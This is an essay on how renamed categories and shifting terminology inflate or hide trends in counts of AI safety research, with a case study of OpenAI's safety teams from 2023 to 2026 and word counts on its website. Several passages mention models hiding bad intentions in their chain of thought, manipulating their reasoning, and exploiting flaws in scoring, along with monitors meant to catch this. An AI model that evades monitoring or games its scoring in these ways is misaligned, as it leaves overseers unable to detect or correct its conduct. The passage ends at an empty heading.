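# Relabeling and changing terminology as a source of error in trends of AI safety research

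## How a change of name can look like a change in research

Relabeling means filing research under a new name while the research itself stays largely the same. This matters in AI safety because most claims about where the field is heading rest on counts, such as the number of papers this year compared with five years ago, or one topic's share of grants compared with another's. People who make these counts sort research by name, and the names in AI safety have changed often since 2015, so a count can rise or fall without anyone doing different work.

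### Trend series and the people who use them

A trend series is a count or share of research in one category, repeated over several years. Whoever makes one has to choose a unit (a paper, a team, a grant), a category and a span of years. A typical example is *Still a drop in the bucket*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles in the category "AI safety" for 2018 to 2023, growth of 312% over the period, and a share of about 2% of all AI research.

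Such figures reach readers outside the field. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a Georgetown count of safety papers, and Our World in Data's *Number of artificial intelligence publications* republishes ETO's wider count of AI papers for a general audience. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly statistical report, the AI Index, and HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) treats a rise from 992 to 1,278 papers at leading conferences as a sign that the subject is growing in importance. Counts are also used in arguments within the field. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the established safety organizations and funders account for a slightly shrinking share of safety papers even as their output grows. That series starts with only nine safety papers in 2019,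 so classifying a single paper differently changes the opening share by about eleven percentage points.

Anyone counting papers by topic also needs a taxonomy, the set of categories into which a reviewer, funder or classifier sorts research. A classifier is a program, often a language model, that assigns papers to categories from their titles and abstracts. Five categories are common. Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Character research concerns the traits, values and manner a model shows across conversations, and how training shapes them. Model welfare concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, and what people would owe them if they do. Policy research covers laws, standards and company rules for AI. Product safety is the work of keeping a released product from harming its users or anyone else, for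 instance with filters and monitoring for abuse.

Research categories overlap, so a study of why a chatbot flatters its users could correctly go under alignment, character or product safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists two items from OpenAI by Miles Wang and colleagues, "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" and "Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization". Someone who counts papers by searching for "persona" would find the first and miss the second. Researchers also disagree on what counts as AI safety research, which makes all these category boundaries easier to move.

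### Four sources of false trends

Suppose a group tests whether users can persuade a model to break its rules. It calls this work "adversarial robustness" one year and relabels it "AI safety" the next, with the same staff running the same tests. Any count of safety papers that relies on the group's own description then goes up.

Meaning drift occurs when a name stays the same but the work it describes changes. Semafor noted that the definition of "AI safety" had recently expanded beyond existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, to include issues such as bias. The Georgetown researchers chose the broader definition for their count, which is defensible for a single year. But someone who tracks the phrase "AI safety" across papers from before and after the expansion is comparing two different bodies of work.

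A boundary change occurs when the person counting papers changes what a category includes. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) divides "responsible AI" into a list of dimensions, and the editors added several for 2025, including environmental sustainability and human oversight. Under the new list, a paper on the electricity used by a training run could count as responsible AI research. If someone counted papers using the old list through 2024 and the new one afterwards, the change of list would look like growth in research.

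A coverage change occurs when an analyst searches more or fewer sources than the year before. Stanford HAI's chapter gives an example of how much this can matter, although it concerns harmful incidents rather than papers. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, lists 362 incidents for all of 2025. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, lists 435 for January 2026 alone. An analyst who switched from the first source to the second at the start of 2026 would mistake the change of source for a sharp rise in incidents.

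Collections of papers change too. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) described the corpus behind ETO's figures as more than 260 million publications from six databases. ETO's *Documentation* now puts it at over 280 million articles from five platforms. Some of that increase is new research, but the set of sources has also changed.

Several of these changes can happen at once. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) replaced outside data providers with an open database called OpenAlex, adopted a different classifier, and applied it only to papers that OpenAlex files under computer science. The report warns that its results differ slightly from earlier editions. Its whole 2013–2023 series comes from the new database, so the risk is in combining numbers from different editions. Some of that risk remains even when the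 method stays the same. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) cautions that its source keeps adding older AI models to its records, so past years' totals may not match those in the previous report.

### The arithmetic of a labeled count

How large can the effect be? Let W be the amount of work of the kind in question, say genuine safety papers, and V all other work. Let r be the share of W that carries the label and f the share of V that carries it. The measured count M is then

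M = r·W + f·V

Epidemiologists use the same identity, written in proportions, for medical tests. In the notation of *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues), r is the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and f is one minus its specificity (the share of healthy people it wrongly flags).

Now hold the work fixed and let only the labels move:

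| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the kind in question (W) | 100 | 100 |
| All other work (V) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of W with the label (r) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share of V with the label (f) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Labeled work that belongs (r·W) | 40 | 80 |
| Labeled work that does not (f·V) | 10 | 40 |
| Measured count (M) | 50 | 120 |

The number of labeled papers has risen by 140%, although the research has not changed. Of the 70 extra papers, 40 come from safety researchers who began to use the label and 30 from people outside the field who did the same. The label has also become less accurate, since four in five labeled papers were about safety in the first year and only two in three were in the second.

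The small change in f distorts the count nearly as much as the much larger change in r, because V is ten times W. Each percentage point on f adds as many papers as ten points on r. In practice the ratio of V to W is even larger. If safety is about 2% of AI research, as ETO estimates, then one more percentage point of other AI papers with the label would add about half as many papers as all genuine safety research. Edwards and colleagues give a similar medical case. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The test wrongly flags about 3% of uninfected people, and correcting for this cuts the estimated prevalence by more than half, to 2.4% (with a wide margin of error).

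The share of genuine safety papers that the counter detects, r, cannot exceed 1, which limits how much growth it can explain. Growth of 312% means that a count has multiplied by about 4.1. If wider use of the label among genuine safety researchers explained all of that growth, the counter must have detected fewer than a quarter of their papers at the start. It seems unlikely that r was that low. The remainder may not be real growth, however, because false positives could also account for it, and ETO warns that its classifier produces some.

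Published accuracy figures give a sense of realistic values. Aiken and colleagues tested a classifier for cybersecurity papers and found a precision of 0.8 and a recall (r) of 0.75, meaning that a fifth of the papers it labeled did not belong and that it missed a quarter of those that did. Its count of 507,828 papers therefore implies a true total of roughly 542,000, which is close because the two errors nearly cancel. They may not keep cancelling, though. Aiken and colleagues note that terminology in such fields evolves and that keyword searches can become outdated. As a search becomes outdated, r can fall from year to year even if nobody changes the search.

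The four sources affect different terms in the identity. Researchers change r and f when they rename their work or stretch a word. A counter who redraws a boundary also changes what belongs in W, and one who searches more sources tends to raise both r and f. Even if r and f stay constant, growth in V can create a false trend. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 report, AI publications in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to more than 242,000 in 2023. If V grew at that rate, false positives would have more than doubled even if safety research did not grow.

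### Why the error does not average out

Changes of label are a confound in a count of papers because the things that change labels also change the work. Relabeling therefore moves together with the change under study, and the count alone isn't enough to separate their effects. By contrast, if an assistant misfiles papers at random, wrongly including some and leaving out others about as often in one year as in the next, a larger sample reduces the effect of chance on the trend.

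A new grant program for alignment gives some people a reason to start alignment research and others a reason to describe their existing work as alignment research, in the same year. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018) proposes that funding agencies use keyword trends to find rising topics to support. If agencies do this and applicants notice, the keyword could rise further. Evidence that applicants choose words to suit funders comes from another field. *Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) compares the titles of articles on e-research, meaning research that depends on shared computing networks, with the titles of 341 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. "Collaborative" was the fourth most frequent term in the project titles but relatively rare in the article titles. The comparison uses word clouds and no statistical test, but it fits the idea that scientists were presenting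 their work to appeal to the agency.

Reputation can also encourage relabeling. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a field's boundary has stronger effects once journals, conferences, funders and departments have fixed it in place. As more comes to depend on being inside the field, people have more reason to adopt its name.

In politics, the classic treatment of this problem concerns police records. The psychologist Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, observed that a "new broom" who changes policy tends to reform the record keeping at the same time. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, reported petty larceny rose sharply, largely because he had also reformed the record keeping, while reported homicides hardly changed. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, drew on Campbell to argue that crime statistics change in response to how people use them.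 There is no obvious reason why counts of research would be different.

Statistical tests don't prevent this error. Campbell listed nine threats to the interpretation of a before-and-after comparison, and significance tests address only one of them, instability. A changed measuring instrument is a separate threat. If papers arrived independently and at random, the rise from 50 to 120 in the earlier example would be more than five standard errors wide, far beyond what chance would produce. That result would be correct, because the count did rise. With a hundred times as many papers, the false growth would still be 140%, and the result would look even more reliable.

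### The opposite error

Dismissing every rise as a change in naming can be just as wrong as taking it at face value. The same two counts, 50 and 120, would also result if r stayed at 0.4, f stayed at 0.01, and genuine work grew from 100 to 275. Attributing the increase to the label's popularity would then miss a near tripling of the research.

Changes in labeling can also hide growth. If genuine work doubles from 100 to 200 papers while the share that carries the label falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the number of labeled papers stays at 80. Campbell described a similar case from Connecticut, where the governor had cracked down on speeding. Slower cars burn less fuel per mile, so officials who estimated miles driven from fuel use with a fixed conversion would have underestimated the mileage, overestimated deaths per mile, and made the crackdown look less effective than it was.

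Campbell's own rule seems right here. A rival explanation can defeat a finding only if it is plausible in the particular case, not just possible. A change of name is a reason to examine the work behind a claim about research, but it can't settle the claim without that examination.

### Five checks

When a label changes, it helps to ask whether the people, methods, outputs, budget or stated aim changed too.

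- **People.** Staff lists and author names show whether the same researchers carried on. They sometimes carry on with a new subject, so continuity of staff is suggestive at most.
- **Methods.** Papers from before and after the change can be compared for their experiments, data and measurements.
- **Outputs.** These are the papers, tools and tests that a group produces, judged by content. Judging them by title would bring the label back in.
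- **Budget.** Money, posts and computing power all count. An organization can rename a budget line as easily as a team, so the sum and what it buys matter more than the heading.
- **Stated aim.** This is the weakest check, since an aim is also a form of words and a manager can rewrite it in an afternoon. But a new aim sometimes comes first, with different work following a year or two later.

The Chicago figures show why all five questions are worth asking. A new form could easily change larceny counts but not homicide counts, and the difference between them revealed that the record-keeping had changed. In research, methods and people are more like the homicide counts, because relabeling doesn't easily change them.

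If the label changed and all five stayed the same, there is a strong case that the work was only relabeled. If the people, methods and outputs changed, the work changed too. Mixed answers support only a narrower claim. For example, a team that doubles its budget and keeps its methods has probably done more of the same research, which is growth but not a move to a new question.

Documents can usually show that a label changed. The conclusion that the work stayed the same is an inference from the checks, and it is stronger when more of them could be carried out. The claim that people changed the label to gain credit is about motive, and it would remain a suspicion even after five negative answers. Establishing more than that would take evidence such as an internal memo or a participant's testimony.

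## Superalignment at OpenAI: the team, the word and the work after 2024

OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in July 2023 and closed it in May 2024. Much of the research continued under other names, although press timelines of OpenAI's supposed retreat from safety tend to begin with the team's closure. Authors outside OpenAI also adopted the word "superalignment".

### The founding and the compute pledge

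In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The main alignment technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's output steer its training. OpenAI expected this to fail once models became too capable for people to supervise reliably. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human ability, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the work.

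Two lines of research in the plan matter for what came later. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. Research on generalization is the study of how a model supervised by people on some tasks behaves on tasks they can't supervise. The team also planned to search models' internals for problems, and to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would detect them.

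The founding of the Superalignment team was partly a relabeling, but its explicit focus on superintelligence and its promised budget were new. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's remark that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. The previous team had worked on training AI with human feedback, and on training it to assist human evaluation and to do alignment research. Assisting human evaluation is close to scalable oversight, and the new team's automated alignment researcher was an existing goal on a larger scale. A count of superalignment teams would therefore go from zero to one in July 2023, although many of the people and ideas were already at OpenAI in June.

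OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to this. They also said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

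According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the total at the end. If OpenAI meant to provide most of it late, a small first allocation would not have broken the promise, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, which left no later years in which to make it up. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total then doubled, the same amount would be only 10% of the new total. It would therefore be a mistake to record a fifth of OpenAI's computing power as safety spending in 2023 on the basis of this ambiguous promise.

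### The closure in May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people by Kahn's account, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

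At that point OpenAI had removed a label and lost two leaders, but most of the researchers still worked there, though many soon left. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system about as capable as a person), about 16 remained in August. His figure covers a wider group than the Superalignment team and rests on one person's knowledge, so subtracting his 16 from Kahn's 25 would be wrong. It is still evidence that researchers left, which renaming a team would not by itself cause.

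### What Mission Alignment was

On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the team's end in February 2026. OpenAI had moved its seven employees to other teams, and Achiam had become the company's "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* describes it as helping employees and the public understand that mission.

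Other outlets described the mission alignment team quite differently. In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, Panda (2026) wrote that the team kept OpenAI's models safe and aligned, and counted it as the second core safety unit the company had disbanded. Data Phoenix described the team's task as communication, but added that it also handled some aspects of "safe and trustworthy" development, such as checking that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission.

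The more technical description seems to come from an OpenAI job posting, *Researcher, Alignment*, which advertises work on a team that tries to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Some press accounts applied these words to Mission Alignment, but the posting refers to "the Alignment team" and doesn't mention Mission Alignment. It also predates Altman's announcement. The Rundown AI had a copy on its job board by 16 September 2024, and Rise's *Research Engineer, Alignment* had the same text by 19 September. OpenAI still had the posting on its website in November 2026, nine months after the news that Mission Alignment had closed.

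The wording alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI reuses it. An OpenAI advertisement for "Human-Centered AI", copied on Interesting Engineering's job board, has nearly the same paragraph. OpenAI could conceivably have once used it for Mission Alignment too. The dates and the team named in the posting are better evidence, and they make it very likely that the posting was for a standing Alignment team that existed before Mission Alignment and outlasted it.

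The two teams are easy to confuse because both names use the word "alignment", though in different senses. The Superalignment team wanted to align AI models with human intent. According to Platformer and Data Phoenix, the Mission Alignment team worked on how well OpenAI and the public understood and followed the company's mission.

### Counting the closed teams

Gizmodo wrote in July 2026 that Mission Alignment "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment, and called Mission Alignment's end the "second dissolution". The technology news site TNW published two tallies of closed teams that summer. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) counted three: Superalignment, Mission Alignment and AGI Readiness, which ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Five weeks later, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also counted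 three, but replaced Mission Alignment with Preparedness, which tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Team | Gizmodo, July 2026 | TNW, July 2026 | TNW, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI Readiness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mission Alignment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preparedness | No | No | Yes |
| Total closures | 2 | 3 | 3 |

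Gizmodo mentions Brundage's departure but doesn't present it as a team closure. TNW's two totals agree by coincidence, and combining the lists gives four. A search for closed teams with "alignment" in their names gives two. The evidence suggests that OpenAI closed one team doing technical alignment research, and wrongly including Mission Alignment would double that count.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW that it had not, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the biological and cyber work. The disagreement is over whether this arrangement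 still counts as a Preparedness team, so two careful people could record it differently.

Counts of departing staff have the same weakness. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) included Achiam in "a spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams and identified him as the former head of mission alignment. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) calls Aleksander Madry a former safety chief in its headline. Madry ran Preparedness until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. He left the company in May 2026, intending to work on how AI could transform the economy, and announced in October that he was returning to OpenAI to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A count based on former titles would record a safety departure in May 2026, nearly two years after Madry's safety job ended.

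### The word in later papers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the research paper the team released in December 2023, describes superalignment as a future problem and proposes a way to study it now by analogy. A weaker AI model stands in for the human supervisor and a stronger model stands in for the superintelligence. Researchers train the stronger model on the weaker one's judgments and measure how well it performs. The paper also proposes a check on this approach. If the findings never proved useful for present-day models, that would suggest the research was on the wrong track.

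Later papers used the word "superalignment" in different ways. *A Moral Imperative* (2024) applies it to superintelligent language models, but its concerns include the difficulty of retraining a model as human ethics and social norms change, a problem that already exists for ordinary chatbots. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) credits OpenAI with the term in a footnote but gives its own definition in machine learning terms.

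*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) departs furthest from OpenAI's use of "superalignment", which meant getting AI to follow human intent. It proposes an "Ultimate Superalignment" in which humans, AGI and superintelligence would design their values together. Humans would also adapt, for example by respecting the privacy of AI systems. Someone could support OpenAI's project and reject this one entirely. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, stays close to the original meaning. It names scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as the two main approaches to superalignment and recommends combining them.

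Some research on the original problem doesn't use the word. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, considers superintelligent systems that know the correct answer to a question when the human who asks it does not. He changes the rules of their interaction with the human so that they have to debate, and leaves their goals as they are. His analysis uses subgame perfect equilibrium, a game theory condition under which each debater's strategy is the best available at every stage of the debate. He finds that such debate makes the outcome more predictable and in some cases better for the human. This is close to what OpenAI meant by scalable oversight in 2023, but neither the title nor the abstract contains "superalignment".

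These six examples are far too few to show how often researchers used the word each year, but they do show how a yearly count could go wrong. A search for "superalignment" in titles would find only two of the six papers, both from 2024. It would miss the paper by the team that made the word famous, because that title doesn't include it, and the 2025 paper, which spells its version "Super Co-alignment". The yearly count would peak in 2024 and then fall to zero, although the six papers run from 2023 to 2026. A full-text search would find more of them but would count "co-alignment" and weak-to-strong generalization as the same research.

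### Where the research went

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024. He announced on X that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which he described as continuing the superalignment mission. Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence in June. A count limited to OpenAI would show Leike's move as a loss to this research, even though part of it had moved to Anthropic.

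Much of the agenda also continued at OpenAI. Its *Researcher, Alignment* posting lists scalable oversight and new ways of using AI in alignment research, so two of the main ideas from 2023 appear there under the older, plainer label "alignment". The *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* posting describes a team that studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems. The team also builds tools already in use, including one that monitors the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another posting, for alignment science, describes training models to "confess" after an answer by reporting honestly where they broke an instruction or exploited a flaw in how their work was scored. Confessions could help with oversight when a human can't spot the fault unaided.

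OpenAI still uses the word "alignment" widely. Its *Alignment Research Blog* was publishing in late 2026, and its *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes a team that works to keep increasingly capable systems controllable. The label is less clear on the company's news pages, where the category headed *Safety* has a web address that still includes "alignment".

*An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), is the fullest statement of the later agenda. It calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because models increasingly work in situations unlike their training and researchers can't be sure that the values they taught will carry over. OpenAI checks this mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI avoids training that reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide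 bad intentions there. Pachocki warns that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without written reasoning.

Pachocki never uses the word "superalignment", but the problem is recognizably the one from 2023. The goal has become broader, though. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated *alignment* researcher, while in 2026 Pachocki writes of an automated *AI* researcher, which would work on alignment but also help to make AI systems more capable. The two phrases are so similar that someone comparing them quickly might miss the change.

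The five checks from the previous section help to compare what happened after the two closures.

| Check | Superalignment, after May 2024 | Mission Alignment, after its closure |
|---|---|---|
| People | Both leaders left; about 25 others took new posts at OpenAI, and many safety staff left by August | Seven employees moved to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist and resigned in July 2026 |
| Methods | Work on oversight and generalization continued | Mostly communication, with no known program of experiments on models |
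| Outputs | Later work on confessions and monitoring in place of the weak-to-strong experiments | No clear record |
| Budget | Well below the pledge before the closure, unknown afterwards | Unknown |
| Stated aim | Similar, without the four-year deadline | Achiam's new role was to study how the world will change |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and lost many of its safety researchers, so the change was more than a relabeling. Research on the same problems continued, however, both at OpenAI and at Anthropic. It is unclear whether OpenAI did more or less of this research after 2024, because the budget after the closure is unknown. Job postings can't settle the question, because they show what work a company wants to hire for but not how many people are doing it.

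The checks give no reason to treat the closure of the Mission Alignment team as a cut in technical alignment research, though OpenAI may have lost something else of value when it stopped having a team devoted to its mission.

### Abandonment or integration

Leike gave the best-known version of the critics' case when he resigned. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources supported him and said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed Altman. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. If so, the original shortage could not have been a punishment for the boardroom fight.

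In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. TNW counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Infobae reported that David Robinson, who had led the drafting of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned in October and published an essay about what he called a broken culture. The same month OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, believes the reason was his repeated warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied any connection with safety concerns.

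OpenAI says it has been integrating safety into its other work. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety required a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on models under development and less on theories about future ones. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to Panda, OpenAI attributed the end of Mission Alignment to a routine reorganization.

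The argument for integration is reasonable. Pachocki notes that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. Human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and reading a model's chain of thought became possible only once models reasoned in writing. On this view, a separate alignment team could end up far from the systems it needs to study. According to TNW, critics reply that a safety team inside a research department has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product.

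These positions are partly about different things. Both would be right if research on scalable oversight continued at full strength while the people doing it lost influence over launches. The number of teams is poor evidence for either position. Better evidence would be how much computing power alignment researchers receive and how often their objections change a release. In one recent example of restraint, OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026 after finding that its hacking abilities might be dangerous, but TNW notes that the company has not said who made the decision.

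Some critics suspect that talk of integration is meant to hide a weakening of safety checks so that products can ship sooner. Gizmodo, whose account of the July departures is critical of OpenAI, concedes that no direct evidence links this to Heidecke's exit.

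## The words on OpenAI's website, 2015 to 2025

Unlike a set of six papers, OpenAI's website has enough text to count a word's use year by year. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) traced how often OpenAI used "ethics", "safety", "alignment" and related words there from its founding in December 2015 to July 2025. They found that safety and risk came to dominate the site while "ethics" stayed rare. They concluded that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting real limits on conduct.

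### What the researchers counted

Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website and reviewed 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" count as one, and totaled the mentions of each concept by year.

In a second method, which needed no preset word list, a program extracted common phrases of two or three words, converted each into numbers representing its meaning, and grouped phrases with similar numbers. The researchers then read and named the groups. The groups overlapped heavily in the web articles, with safety at the center, while groups such as law and governance stood apart in the publications. Finally, the researchers manually checked the web articles that contained a form of "ethics" or had a safety tag.

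These are some of their yearly totals for the web articles:

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe/safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

Someone who used these totals to measure research would conclude that between 2022 and 2024 OpenAI cut its alignment work by 30% and increased its safety work almost elevenfold.

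### Two meanings of "policy"

The typical meaning of "policy" in these totals clearly changed over time. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, a policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action. OpenAI did a lot of this research in its early years, and the phrases that contributed to the 2017 peak include "train policy" and "policy gradient", a method of improving such a rule in small steps. By 2023 and 2024, the typical phrases were "usage policy", "safety policy" and "policy proposals", which belong to governance and compliance.

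A reader who didn't know this would think OpenAI's interest in AI policy peaked in 2017, collapsed by 2020, when there were 10 mentions, and then recovered. OpenAI probably had little interest in AI policy in 2017. Wilfley and colleagues noticed the change in meaning by looking at the neighboring words, but their yearly totals still combine both meanings of "policy". OpenAI was still doing reinforcement learning in 2024, so it is unclear how many of that year's 122 mentions concern governance.

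The count for "safe" has a milder version of the same problem. It jumped from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, then fell to 27 in 2020. One of the main phrases in 2019 was "safety gym environment", from Safety Gym, a platform OpenAI released for testing reinforcement learning programs. A product name repeated throughout an article can raise a whole year's total. The name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably had a similar effect in 2024. Counting articles that contain a word, instead of every mention, would reduce this distortion.

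OpenAI also defines safety broadly, as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", and repeats this definition in a footnote in *Hello World*. That could include almost anything a company does to prevent harm. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded beyond its use in safety science to include less severe harms and new kinds of harm. The connotations of "safety" and "alignment" have changed too. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* recounts a conversation with a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. This is only an anecdote, but if it is typical, a writer could now choose either word for reasons that have little to do with the research.

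### What companies include under "safety"

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined this breadth in 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They took the top 25 results for each company from a Google search for any of the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They had planned to use only documents that mention "safety", but widened the search because so much of the material raised related concerns. They coded the documents by hand, looking at both what the companies discuss and how they present their own role.

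The resulting picture of safety is very broad, including tests for biological weapons risks, rules for users and a promise not to train on business customers' data by default. De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility across developers, users and governments, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. The companies also described safety as a process that continues after release, because they can't foresee every use while a product is still in the laboratory. A company that sees safety this way has reason to keep writing about it for as long as its product is on sale.

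Responsibility was a major theme, which isn't surprising because "responsibility" was a search term. The finding about accountability is more informative, because the documents left it unclear even though "accountability" was also a search term. De and colleagues describe their readings as interpretive and call for studies that follow the language over time. All their documents date from July 2025 or earlier, and they did not compare one year with another, so their work shows how broad "safety" had become but not when it broadened. Repeating the search later would not be enough to determine this, because Google's ranking of the results could also change.

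### Tags that change after publication

OpenAI's website also sorts articles with tags. Counting tags instead of words can still mislead, because OpenAI can change the tag on an old article at any time. An archived copy shows that OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment" in February 2023. When Wilfley and colleagues looked later, the article appeared only under "Safety".

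OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still discusses both subjects. It includes a plan to develop new alignment techniques, with AI helping people evaluate the output of more complex models. This is an unusually clean example of relabeling because the article is the same one before and after the change.

OpenAI also seems to have renamed the whole category, not just this article's tag. In a copy from March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the "Safety" tag links to the news category whose address still includes "alignment". If OpenAI renamed the category, every article in it lost the word "alignment" from its tag at once, including articles that were years old. A count of 2023 articles with "alignment" in the tag could then be substantial if made in 2023 and zero if made in 2025.

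Wilfley and colleagues interpret the change as "discursive signalling", a way for OpenAI to frame its work for the public. That is possible, but simply tidying the website's menu would produce the same result. The old word remained in the page's address, which slightly favours the second explanation, since a company anxious to remove the word could have changed the address too.

Even over a single year, counting tags and counting words can give opposite impressions of OpenAI's interest in safety. The number of News articles tagged "Safety" fell from 13 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, while mentions of "safe" and its related forms across the site rose by 79%.

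The researchers also found that only 7 of the 52 Research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" used a form of "ethics" in the text. This is a poor estimate of how much of the work was about ethics, because an article about biased outputs can deal with an ethical question without using the word. Counting all 52 as ethics research would also be risky, because the joint tag fits an article that is only about safety.

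OpenAI's pages have continued to change since the study. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy documents, recorded changes to OpenAI's safety page on 19 August and 5 September 2026. Comparing two versions, ConductAtlas noted that OpenAI had removed several links to system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and added a "Load more" button, so a program that collects only the links visible when the page opens would record fewer documents. The page also used the label "Company" for a post on pacing the development of models with dangerous hacking abilities and "Research" for one on monitoring models' reasoning, so a count of posts tagged "Safety" would miss both.

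### Testing the yearly totals

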